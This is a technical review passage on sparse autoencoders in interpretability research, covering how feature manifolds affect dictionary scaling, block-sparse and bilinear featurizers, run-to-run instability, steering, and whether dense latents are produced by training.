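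### How many latents a manifold can absorb

Splitting has a cost for the rest of the dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled training as a choice about how to divide $N$ latents between features. Feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs, and giving it $n_i$ latents leaves a loss of $L(n_i)$. Training should therefore minimize

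$$\sum_i p_i\, L(n_i) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every feature is a single direction, the solution is one latent for each of the $N$ most common features. A manifold behaves differently because each extra latent improves the fit a little more. Suppose frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. At the best division, one more latent must bring the same benefit wherever it goes, so $p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is equal for all features. This gives

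$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of all latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents would yield only five times as many features.

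A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which the most common feature was the only manifold, and its loss fell very slowly. Only about 3 million of the 100 million latents went to separate features.

### Whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because they don't know $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model. To estimate $\beta$, they trained L1 SAEs on spheres with a fixed radius. In six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

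Estimates of $\alpha$ are even less certain. In two of Google's published Gemma Scope SAEs, latent frequencies fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which the paper estimates an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by the paper's formula, the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these SAEs in the harmless regime. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, gives an $\alpha$ of 0.07 to 0.34, which is above 0.05 and therefore in the harmful regime.

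The best evidence against runaway splitting comes from varying a feature's strength. When Michaud and colleagues used points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, instead of at a fixed radius, the loss stopped improving at about $2d$ latents for a $d$-dimensional feature. The SAE had apparently learned two opposite latents for each dimension. Real features also vary in strength, as the weekday cone shows.

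The encoder probably explains this. A ReLU latent activates when a dot product exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold is low enough for the latent to respond to a point at distance 0.5 from the origin, it will also respond to points at distance 2 that are up to 75 degrees away from its direction. It therefore can't cover a narrow tile at every distance. A TopK SAE compares latents with each other, and doubling a point's distance from the origin need not change which latent is largest. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, so their reassuring result may not extend to TopK.

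They also looked for crowded directions in real dictionaries. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a neighbour pointing almost the same way, though some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97 similarity. In the one they examined, every such neighbour was dead, so these pairs weren't sharing a manifold. The scarcity of close, live neighbours makes dense tiling of circles and curves unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about higher-dimensional features. Even among 10,000 random directions in eight dimensions, a direction's nearest neighbour typically has a similarity of only about 0.94.

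The character-count curve gives another reason to doubt unlimited tiling, which would have narrowed the latents' ranges in larger dictionaries. The ranges stayed much the same. The evidence suggests that real SAEs often use more latents than a manifold needs, but not that manifolds take up most of the dictionary. Counting the latents on several known manifolds as the dictionary grows would test this directly.

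### Geometry and reconstruction error across layers

Enlarging the dictionary reduces reconstruction error more in some layers than in others. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, studied 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows and compared this rate with the geometry of the layer's activations, mainly intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which nearby activations differ. They measured curvature mainly by how much worse a flat fit becomes when a neighbourhood grows from 30 activations to 200.

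Layers with more curved activations gained less from larger dictionaries. Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the rate of improvement across layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Because curvature and this rate both change smoothly with depth, the researchers also predicted the rate for blocks of layers left out of the fit. Predictions from intrinsic dimension and curvature together had an $R^2$ of 0.83 in the 2B model and 0.96 in the 9B model. The best formula based only on depth had an $R^2$ of −0.29 and 0.18, where a negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing the average. But after fitting a flexible curve in depth to all the layers, the researchers could not predict the remaining variation from geometry.

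Zaher and colleagues separated the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature by training TopK SAEs with up to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active, on 150 artificial manifolds. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell as the SAEs grew, and curvature explained 9%. For the error that remained at the largest size, curvature explained 51% of the variation and dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

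The paper also argues that, with a small, fixed number of active latents, curvature leaves an error that no dictionary can remove. The circle is a counterexample, since its error with one active latent is $\sin(\pi/N)$, which falls to zero as $N$ grows. The paper's conclusion makes the more careful claim that the error shrinks only slowly over the dictionary sizes people can train.

The Gemma result also does not show that SAEs are tiling concepts. The study measured the whole cloud of activations in each layer. It did not measure individual manifolds, such as temperature, or count the latents on them. A cloud made only of sparse sums of one-dimensional features could also look curved by this measure, because a larger neighbourhood would include activations with different features present. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes. The larger SAEs were generally trained on more tokens, but the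 largest probably needed far more than they got.

### Unstable dictionaries

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds explain why SAEs trained on the same data often learn different latents. Two runs can divide a manifold differently and both be right, as in the artificial-circle tests. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared 131,000-latent SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents matched between runs.

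Some evidence supports the manifold explanation. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of SAE, the decoder directions matched poorly, but the codes matched well on points from a known manifold. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted a latent as reappearing if another run had a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same subspace each time.

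However, that subspace is far larger than a circle or a curve, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. The unstable latents also don't look like pieces of a manifold for temperature or the calendar. They were active less often than the stable ones, had little effect on the model's predictions, and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation.

A finely tiled circle wouldn't count as unstable by this measure. If two runs each place seven evenly spaced latents on the same circle, every latent in one run is within 26 degrees of a latent in the other, so their similarity is at least 0.90. The explanation works better for features with three or more dimensions and few latents. In three dimensions, a direction can have a similarity of only 0.58 to the nearest of six latents arranged in opposite pairs.

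The training method also affects how consistent SAEs are between runs. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes this to two freedoms in standard SAEs: the encoder and decoder can be rescaled against each other without changing the output, and they can learn different directions. Its method of aligning them made both ReLU and TopK SAEs more consistent. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Manifolds may contribute to instability, but they can't be the whole explanation if changing the training method on the same activations reduces it.

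### Weak steering with single latents

The same group argues that steering with one latent often fails because it pushes the activation off the manifold. This could happen on the weekday circle, where Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. Adding Thursday's direction at full strength to Monday's vector gives a vector less than half as long as either, and it points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday instead of toward Thursday.

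Latents can also steer poorly, even when they seem relevant to a concept, because they detect it in the input but have little effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes these from latents that make the model produce the concept, which steered much better. The same distinction applies to one-dimensional features, so a failed attempt at steering isn't evidence of a manifold.

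*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) is closer to the splitting account. It criticizes methods that rank latents separately, because they can miss low-ranked latents that point in similar directions to the chosen ones, and it adds these neighbours to the steering vector, weighted by similarity. This makes sense if an SAE has divided one concept between several latents. But the combined vector still moves activations in a straight line, so any improvement over a single latent would be evidence of splitting and not of a curved path. Testing the claim about curvature would require comparing single-latent steering on known manifolds and on ordinary one-dimensional features, using latents with equally strong effects on the output.

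## Dictionaries built from subspaces

An ordinary SAE tends to fragment a manifold because its sparsity constraint counts every active latent separately. Several research groups have built dictionaries whose constraint counts blocks instead. A block is a small set of directions that switch on or off together. An active block counts once, whatever the proportions in which it combines its directions, so a single block can represent a whole circle.

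### Paying for blocks

With an L0 penalty, the ordinary objective is

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \#\{i : f_i \neq 0\}$$

and the group-sparse objective is

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_g D_g\, z_g \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot \#\{g : z_g \neq 0\}$$

The columns of $D_g$ are the $b$ directions in block $g$, and $z_g$ holds $b$ coordinates, which can be positive or negative. Setting $b = 1$ gives the ordinary objective with latents of either sign.

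On a circle of radius 1, an ordinary dictionary can bring its loss close to $\lambda$ only by adding more and more directions. A single block with two perpendicular directions stores the point at angle $\theta$ as $z = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Its error is zero and its loss is exactly $\lambda$, so adding more directions would not help.

Putting unrelated features in one block also lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose two independent one-dimensional features are each active on 5% of tokens. With two separate latents, the average penalty is $0.1\lambda$ per token. With one block holding both, it is $0.0975\lambda$, because the penalty applies only once when both are active. If the features always occurred together, sharing a block would halve the penalty. Sharing never increases the penalty, so a block that uses two dimensions may hold two separate features instead of one two-dimensional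 feature.

### The main designs

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, introduced Goodfire's block-sparse featurizers, which come in three versions:

- The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest coordinate vectors.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the $k$ longest, but it makes the directions within a block perpendicular and uses the decoder's directions for encoding too.
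- The group lasso version shortens every block's vector by a learned amount, removes blocks that reach zero, and penalizes the total length.

None of them uses a ReLU. A ReLU would limit a two-dimensional block to non-negative coordinates, which cover at most half of its plane, and only a quarter if the block's two directions are perpendicular.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi also keep the longest blocks, but they add a penalty equal to the sum of the singular values of $D_g E_g$, where $E_g$ is the block's encoder. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions, and penalizing them tends to remove dimensions that contribute little to a block.

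### How many single directions a subspace needs

Dalili and Mahdavi's lower bound for ordinary dictionaries comes down to a counting argument. For a $d$-dimensional feature that fills a patch of a sphere of radius $t$, any $k$ active directions span a flat subspace. The points within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it make up a share of the patch proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. A dictionary of $N$ directions offers at most $N^k$ such subspaces, so covering the whole patch requires

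$$N^k \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{t}\right)^{d-k} \ge c$$

Solving for $N$ gives the bound's exponent, $(d-k)/k$.

The formula assumes that the feature fills a patch, which is true of a circle in a plane but not of a thin curve through six dimensions. With one active latent, the formula would give an exponent of 5 for a six-dimensional feature, but the number of directions needed for the curve grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

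The bound also applies only when a feature has more dimensions than there are latents available to represent it. An SAE with 120 active latents can use two or three of them for a circle, and the theorem doesn't imply that it must split the circle further.

A second theorem shows that, under ideal conditions, the new objective favours using a single block for a feature. The data must contain only one feature, spread evenly over a full sphere, and the blocks must be wide enough to hold it. If only one block may be active and the singular-value penalty is positive but not too large, every optimal solution sends almost all points to the same block. The penalty is needed because, without it, two blocks that each spanned the plane could split the points of a circle between them and still have zero error. Dalili and Mahdavi have not extended this guarantee to activations that combine several features.

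### What makes a comparison fair

A block dictionary may reconstruct activations better than an ordinary one simply because it uses more coordinates. Sixteen active blocks of three directions each supply 48 coordinates, so comparing them with 16 active latents favours the blocks.

When both dictionaries have the same total number of directions and active coordinates, the advantage shifts to the ordinary one. With signed latents, it could copy any code the blocks produce, and it could also activate combinations of directions that the blocks don't allow. Blocks should therefore reconstruct slightly worse, unless the ordinary SAE trains badly. A small gap in reconstruction would suggest that the grouping suits the data.

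Another way to make the comparison fair is to measure description length, the number of bits needed to name the active units, record their coordinates, correct the remaining error and store the dictionary. Naming 16 of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits, while naming 48 of 24,576 separate directions takes about 497. Grouping saves bits only if the directions in a block are useful together, since a bad grouping needs more blocks or leaves a larger error. But grouping two separate features that often occur together would also save bits.

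Shuffling the groups tests whether it matters which directions share a block. An analyst keeps the learned directions, assigns them to blocks at random, and refits the codes with the same number of active blocks. If the learned groups do no better than the random ones, any advantage comes from the block format itself. If they do better, the directions within a block are related, though they may still belong to several features that tend to occur together.

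Synthetic data can settle that last question because the researcher knows the true features. The data should include one-dimensional features as well as manifolds to check whether the method creates multidimensional features that aren't there.

### Tests with known features

Fel and colleagues built artificial activations from 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half of the features were lines, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of four features, without noise. The features needed nearly 240 dimensions in total, so they had to share dimensions, unlike those in the earlier test by Bhalla and colleagues.

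The researchers matched each feature to one block and measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 for a method that was given the active features. A TopK SAE scored 0.53, even though it could use as many latents per feature as the feature had dimensions. The test shows that training can find blocks when the data are sums of low-dimensional features, but not that real activations have this structure.

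Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) repeated this kind of test in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* with an SAE that had the same number of parameters. They also grouped the SAE's latents after training, using statistics of when they were active. The table shows the average share of each feature's variance that the dictionaries recovered.

| Dictionary | Features active independently | Features active in correlated groups |
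|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents, best grouping after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grassmannian blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping the latents afterwards closed about 70% of the gap when the features were independent, and a little over half when they were correlated. Much of the blocks' advantage therefore comes from grouping the directions that belong together. The blocks' score of 0.77 is well below Goodfire's results on similar data. Fel and colleagues reported the best settings from a sweep, which may explain part of the difference.

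Blocks also split manifolds, though less than SAEs do. In ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point, some manifolds occupied one block in some runs and two in others. When there were two, they usually held nearly perpendicular parts of the manifold. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, and raising the number of active blocks from four to eight made every feature split.

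To reduce splitting, Jerpelea and Ananthram made overlapping blocks compete, so that usually only the stronger one could be active on a given input. As a result, the share of manifolds that a single block recovered well rose from 77% to 90%.

Dalili and Mahdavi varied the dimension of the features instead. With 64 active latents, a TopK SAE used about 8 latents for a four-dimensional feature and 32 for a sixteen-dimensional one, or two per dimension. When they allowed only 32 active latents, the four-dimensional features still took 8, but the sixteen-dimensional ones spread over an average of 647. Their own method needed about two blocks of eight directions for the largest features. The SAE results support the idea that ordinary SAEs fragment features when they have too few active latents, and suggest that low-dimensional features such as circles may not be fragmented much.

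The blocks did worse than the SAE on one-dimensional features, the simplest kind. At the tighter setting, the blocks explained 91.6% of the variance of these features and the SAE explained 99.6%.

### Blocks in vision models

Goodfire's main test on a real network used DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on its final-layer activations for image patches. They compared description lengths when reconstructions explained 80% of the variance, because performance on classification and segmentation hardly dropped at that level, although depth estimation needed about 90%.

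Grassmannian blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. For the vanilla version, the best size ranged from one (a single direction) to three, depending on the setting. Fel and colleagues caution that the differences near the best size were small, and they trust the general trend more than any particular number.

Their curves hold the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed while the block size grows. A dictionary with blocks of three therefore has three times as many directions and active coordinates as its single-direction baseline. Both have the same number of units to identify, so the saving in description length must come from a smaller remaining error. Description length includes the extra coordinates and directions, so this saving is better evidence than reconstruction alone. A stricter comparison would match the number of directions and active coordinates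 by comparing 4,096 blocks of four (16 active) to 16,384 single directions (64 active). The sweep included both sizes.

*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* also examines how many dimensions each block uses. When blocks were given 16 dimensions, their average stable rank, which compares the total variation in a block with the variation along its strongest direction, levelled off near 3. From this, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions.

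That conclusion depends on the measure. Effective rank, which gives more weight to weaker directions, was about 10 for the vanilla and Grassmannian versions at the same block size. Neither measure distinguishes a three-dimensional feature from three separate lines that share a block, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks made up of separate lines in their synthetic test.

The most convincing vision example comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that detect curves at particular angles. Individual neurons and SAE latents each cover a narrow range of angles, but one 16-dimensional block was active at every angle. When Fel and colleagues rotated an artificial curve through a full turn, 59% of the variance in the block's output followed a wave with one cycle, 18% a wave with two and 12% a wave with three. The network's own response had the same three leading waves, and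 a control with random noise produced almost none of the second and third. The pattern therefore came from the network rather than the block, and it can be compared with a known variable, the curve's angle.

Blocks also identified ImageNet classes better than single latents did, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers used labelled images to choose the best direction within each block, which isn't possible with a single latent. They also steered an image generator with a block for pretzels and got pretzels of different shapes, but they didn't test whether an SAE would have done worse. When Jerpelea and Ananthram applied blocks to two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were split among several blocks, and removing a feature had a visible effect only when they removed several blocks at once.

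### Blocks in language models

The evidence from language models comes mainly from Dalili and Mahdavi, who compared closely matched dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each dictionary had 24,576 directions and about 120 active coordinates, and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text. Dalili and Mahdavi's own dictionary grouped its directions into 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active. The baselines were TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and the table gives the best baseline result for each measure.

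| Measure (%) | Best ordinary SAE | Subspace-aware SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality with reconstructed activations | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Absorption of first-letter features | 21.7 | 11.3 |
| Absorption of concept families | 46.4 | 23.9 |
| Identifying the family member from six directions | 68.9 | 86.2 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 88.4 | 83.2 |

On the first measure, where unchanged activations score 100%, the blocks lost about four times as much as the best SAE, although both losses were small. One would expect the blocks to do worse here at equal size, so greater flexibility can't explain their better results elsewhere.

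Absorption happens when the main latents for a feature are weak or silent and other latents represent it instead, so a lower score is better. The first-letter test is a fairly even comparison because it scores individual coordinates for every dictionary. The blocks did not always score best on it. With 60 active coordinates, they scored 10.7% and BatchTopK scored 9.1%.

The test on concept families, such as weekdays and countries, compares a whole block with a single latent. Reducing the block size from six to two raised the blocks' absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, nearly as high as the best SAE's. Most of the blocks' advantage on this test therefore depends on their width.

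The test of family members allowed both methods the same number of directions, but its selection rule favoured blocks because a unit qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that responds only to Tuesday would normally fail, even though it identifies Tuesday perfectly. With up to 24 directions, the gap narrowed to 94.8% against 86.7%.

Dalili and Mahdavi also trained their method on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where one block held the months in a ring in calendar order. Removing that block's subspace from an earlier month name reduced the probability of predicting a month from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing control subspaces had little effect. This shows that the model uses something in the subspace to predict months, but the experiment doesn't test whether a position on the ring determines which month the model predicts.

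Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks may not suit language or video, where features may depend on time or form hierarchies. Later work has also concentrated on other kinds of model. For example, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies blocks to robot control.

### Reconstructing products instead of activations

The bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and Gauderis, whose latents multiply two dot products, reconstruct the table of all products $x_i x_j$ between pairs of coordinates, instead of the activation itself. For a model with 1,000 dimensions, this table has a million entries. Dooms and Gauderis avoid building it by writing the error in terms of the latent values $f$:

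$$\lVert \hat{X} - X \rVert^2 = f^{T}(BB^{T})f - 2f^{T}f + \lVert X \rVert^2$$

Here $X$ is the table written as one long vector, and each row of $B$ holds one latent's weights on the entries of $X$. Since $\lVert X \rVert^2$ equals $\lVert x \rVert^4$, all three terms can be computed without building the full table. A separate penalty encourages each latent to be strongly active on only a few tokens, without shrinking its values overall.

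On a circle in the plane of $u$ and $v$, a sum of two squares gives

$$(u\cdot x)^2 + (v\cdot x)^2 = r^2$$

The result is the same at every angle, so one combined latent can detect that some month is present. To find out which month, an analyst projects the activation onto $u$ and $v$. Other products in the same plane can vary with the angle, but they give the same value at opposite points, so they can't distinguish January from July. Multiplying $u \cdot x$ by a component that all the months share removes this ambiguity.

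A follow-up on language models, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), lets each latent combine several squares from a shared list. It reports that these composite latents reduced reconstruction error, and that autoencoders with different constraints found the same subspaces but learned different latents. Examples from Qwen 3.5 include a latent for years and another for places and other words connected with the United States.

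Agreement about the subspaces is useful evidence that the method finds something stable. The lower error is weaker evidence of multidimensional features, because a composite latent is more flexible than a single square. The error is also not directly comparable with an SAE's, since the two methods reconstruct different things.

### Choosing and reading a block

Researchers have to choose the block size, and the best size depends on the task. In a smaller GPT-2 dictionary with 30 active coordinates, Dalili and Mahdavi found that reducing the block size from six to two halved first-letter absorption but more than doubled absorption for concept families. Their singular-value penalty only partly adjusts the size. On synthetic data, it reduced the effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above 1.

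Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing block sizes but could not make it work. Larger blocks tended to have longer coordinate vectors, so they became active in place of smaller ones. Correcting for size made the smallest blocks active too often. Features also settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there.

Blocks that are too large can merge features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three unrelated lines in one block. In GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi found a block that responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. The block might represent one general feature for time or contain four separate features. The separability and mixture indices of Engels and colleagues could help decide between these, since they test whether a cloud of points splits into simpler parts. In vision, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects in the images to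 guide how the groups form.

A block's coordinates have no fixed meaning. If we rotate its directions and rotate its coordinates to match, the reconstruction and the block's strength stay the same, so a single coordinate can't be treated as a named variable the way a latent can. Fel and colleagues use principal component analysis to choose the axes after training. This doesn't determine the axes for an evenly filled circle, because the variance is the same in every direction. An analyst then needs outside information, such as the dates in the text, to work out what each position means.

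## Whether dense latents are produced by training

Ideally, each SAE latent is inactive on most tokens, but the common designs also produce some latents that are active on a large share of tokens. Grouping directions into blocks doesn't prevent this, since a block can be active as often as a single latent. Some researchers suspect that SAE training creates these latents and have tried to remove them. Others think the model itself carries signals that are nearly always present, so any faithful dictionary would need latents that are often active.

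### Density

A latent's density $\omega_i$ is the share of tokens on which it is active. The densities of all latents add up to the average L0. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense if its density is above 0.1. This cut-off is a convention, and the paper also counts latents above 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3.

Dense latents are few but account for a disproportionate share of a dictionary's activity. A published JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, has about 105 dense latents (0.6% of the dictionary), based on figures from Sun and colleagues. On average, at least ten of them are active on each token. The share of dense latents is roughly constant through the middle layers and rises in the last two.

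The number of dense latents also depends on the type of SAE. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tend to have more of them than Gated SAEs, an older design that uses an L1 penalty and computes which latents are active separately from how strongly they activate. Training therefore has some effect on how many dense latents there are, even if it doesn't create the signals behind them.

### Why a signed quantity takes two latents

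Suppose a model tracks how far into a text each token is, and stores this as $s\,v$, where $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $s$ runs evenly from −1 at the start to 1 at the end. Latent values can't be negative, so a latent with direction $v$ can represent only the second half of the text. A latent with direction $-v$ can represent the first half:

$$f_+ = \max(s, 0), \qquad f_- = \max(-s, 0), \qquad f_+ v + f_-(-v) = s\,v$$

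The two latents have values 0.6 and 0 at $s = 0.6$, and 0 and 0.3 at $s = -0.3$. Each is active on half of the tokens, and exactly one is active whenever $s$ is nonzero, so the pair adds 1 to the L0 of each of those tokens.

An L0 penalty reduces these densities slightly, because activating a latent lowers the total loss only when $s^2$ is above $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.04$, both latents are inactive when $s$ is between −0.2 and 0.2, and each is active on 40% of tokens.

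Gao and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2 small. In every SAE they inspected, the two densest latents were one that activated more strongly later in the text (active on about 40% of tokens) and one that activated more strongly earlier (about 35%). They suspected that TopK was cutting off the weaker values of both. The two latents look like the positive and negative halves of one axis, although Gao and colleagues don't report the angle between them.

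An SAE could also reconstruct every point on the line with a single latent of value $s + 1$, if the decoder's offset includes $-v$. But this latent is inactive only near the start of the text. With $\lambda = 0.04$, it is active on 90% of tokens, compared with 80% for the pair together, and its total loss is 0.037, compared with 0.035 for the pair. Under an L1 penalty the pair is clearly better, because its values add up to 0.5 on average, while the single latent's value averages 1. The pair's advantage grows if the quantity is usually close to zero.

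### Reasons to suspect training

Dense latents can result from allowing too many active latents. When $k$, the number of active latents, is close to the dimension of the activations, a TopK SAE can reconstruct them well by ignoring sparse features and learning the first $k$ principal components. To look for such solutions, Gao and colleagues measured the average density of the densest latents in their GPT-2 small SAEs, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Many dense latents appeared from around $k = 256$, especially at $k = 512$. At $k = 512$, the latents were also noticeably harder to interpret, removing one no longer affected only a few outputs, and adding more latents to the dictionary improved reconstruction much less.

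Setting L0 too low may also produce dense latents. Experiments on artificial data show that an SAE with too few active latents can improve its reconstruction by mixing correlated features into the same latent. Such a latent might be active whenever any of those features is present. If one feature is active on 8% of tokens, another on 7%, and both on 2%, a latent that responds to either is active on 13% of tokens, although neither feature is dense.

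Gao and colleagues also saw pairs of dense latents with nearly opposite directions. They guessed that these pairs were signs of "optimization failure", in which one latent is often active when it shouldn't be and training creates an opposite latent to cancel the mistakes. The less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable, which fits the idea that it only corrects errors.

Two latents can cancel only if both are active on the same token, whereas the two halves of a signed line never are. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that most dense latents have an opposite partner and that the two are never active on the same token. This is good evidence against the cancellation account, at least for the SAEs in that paper.

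Being hard to interpret is weaker evidence that a dense latent is an artifact. A latent for a general property of the text may show no obvious pattern in a handful of examples, even if the property is real, whereas a rare latent for a landmark is easy to recognize from that many. The difficulty still matters in practice, because dense latents are active on a large share of the tokens an analyst examines.

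### Penalizing density

The ordinary L0 penalty doesn't discourage dense latents in particular. Averaged over tokens, it equals $\lambda\sum_i \omega_i$, so one latent active on half of all tokens costs the same as 50 latents active on 1% each. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in work at Google DeepMind in 2025, replaced it with a penalty that grows faster than density:

$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i\left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

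The constant $\omega_0$ is the density at which the extra term equals the ordinary one. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the penalty rises from $0.5\lambda$ to $3\lambda$ for a latent active on half of all tokens, but by only a tenth for a latent active on 1% of tokens.

The researchers trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, setting $\omega_0$ to 0.1 or 0.01. The penalty largely eliminated the dense latents and, particularly with $\omega_0 = 0.1$, left the rest of the density distribution almost unchanged.

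Removing dense latents with a penalty made reconstruction slightly worse than in standard JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0, though the new SAEs still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the latents' scores. To score each latent, a language model described it from examples, then used the description to predict its values on other text. The plain average over latents showed no clear pattern, and the JumpReLU variants did slightly worse than TopK and Gated SAEs. Smith and colleagues preferred to weight each latent by its density, since an uninterpretable latent does more harm if it is often active. By that measure, the penalty mostly helped when L0 was high, and Gated SAEs scored best when L0 was low.

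We can't tell from these scores whether the penalty removed a fault or hid a signal. Smith and colleagues worried that it might only split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Such splits greatly reduce the penalty. Replacing one latent of density 0.5 with ten of density 0.05 lowers it from $3\lambda$ to $0.75\lambda$ and leaves L0 unchanged. For example, an SAE could use separate latents for the same signal in different kinds of text. Each would be easier to describe because it would be active in narrower contexts, but the dictionary would describe the model less well.

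A reader made a similar objection in the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, suggesting that the dense latents might be axes of a dense subspace or of a common multidimensional feature. One of the researchers replied that this was quite plausible and that they were sharing the penalty as an idea for others to build on. They had not tested the penalty on practical tasks such as steering.

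An L1 penalty might also remove dense latents. A developer of JumpReLU SAEs guessed that it would, in the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, but had not checked. The developer also noted that the penalty gives worse reconstruction at the same sparsity.

### Retraining without the dense subspace

If training produces dense latents whatever the activations contain, they should reappear after someone removes the directions they use. Sun and colleagues tested this in four steps:

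1. Train a TopK SAE on a billion tokens of web text, using activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and find its dense latents.
2. Remove from every activation its component in the subspace that those latents span.
3. Train a new SAE on what remains, and measure the density of its latents.
4. As a control, remove the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents from the original activations and train a third SAE.

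Removing the dense subspace left almost no dense latents in the new SAE, whether the dictionary had 16,384 or 32,768 latents. The control SAE still had many. Since $k$ had not changed, the new SAE evidently used rarer latents in place of the dense ones.

Longer training didn't remove dense latents either. Their number stabilized within about the first 100,000 training steps.

Sun and colleagues also measured how often dense latents form opposite pairs. The antipodality score of latent $i$ is

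$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\Big(\cos\big(e_i, e_j\big)\,\cos\big(d_i, d_j\big)\Big)$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder direction, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity. If two latents have an encoder similarity of −0.96 and a decoder similarity of −0.95, their product is 0.91. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, because both similarities would be positive. The researchers checked for this and found that scores approached 1 only when both similarities were close to −1.

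The score rose strongly with density. Most dense latents, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and at different layers.

Counting dense latents overstates the number of dense signals when the latents form antipodal pairs, because each pair represents one line. If all 105 dense latents in the last-layer SAE formed pairs, they would represent only about 50 lines in a 2,304-dimensional space. The pairs alone don't show that a signal comes from the model, since an SAE would use a pair for any line along which activations take both signs, including a meaningless one.

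### What the ablation proves

The retraining experiment is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations. Retraining after the ablation still used random starting weights and the same general form of loss, but the dense latents didn't come back. The control also shows that removing the directions of an arbitrary set of latents is not enough to prevent them.

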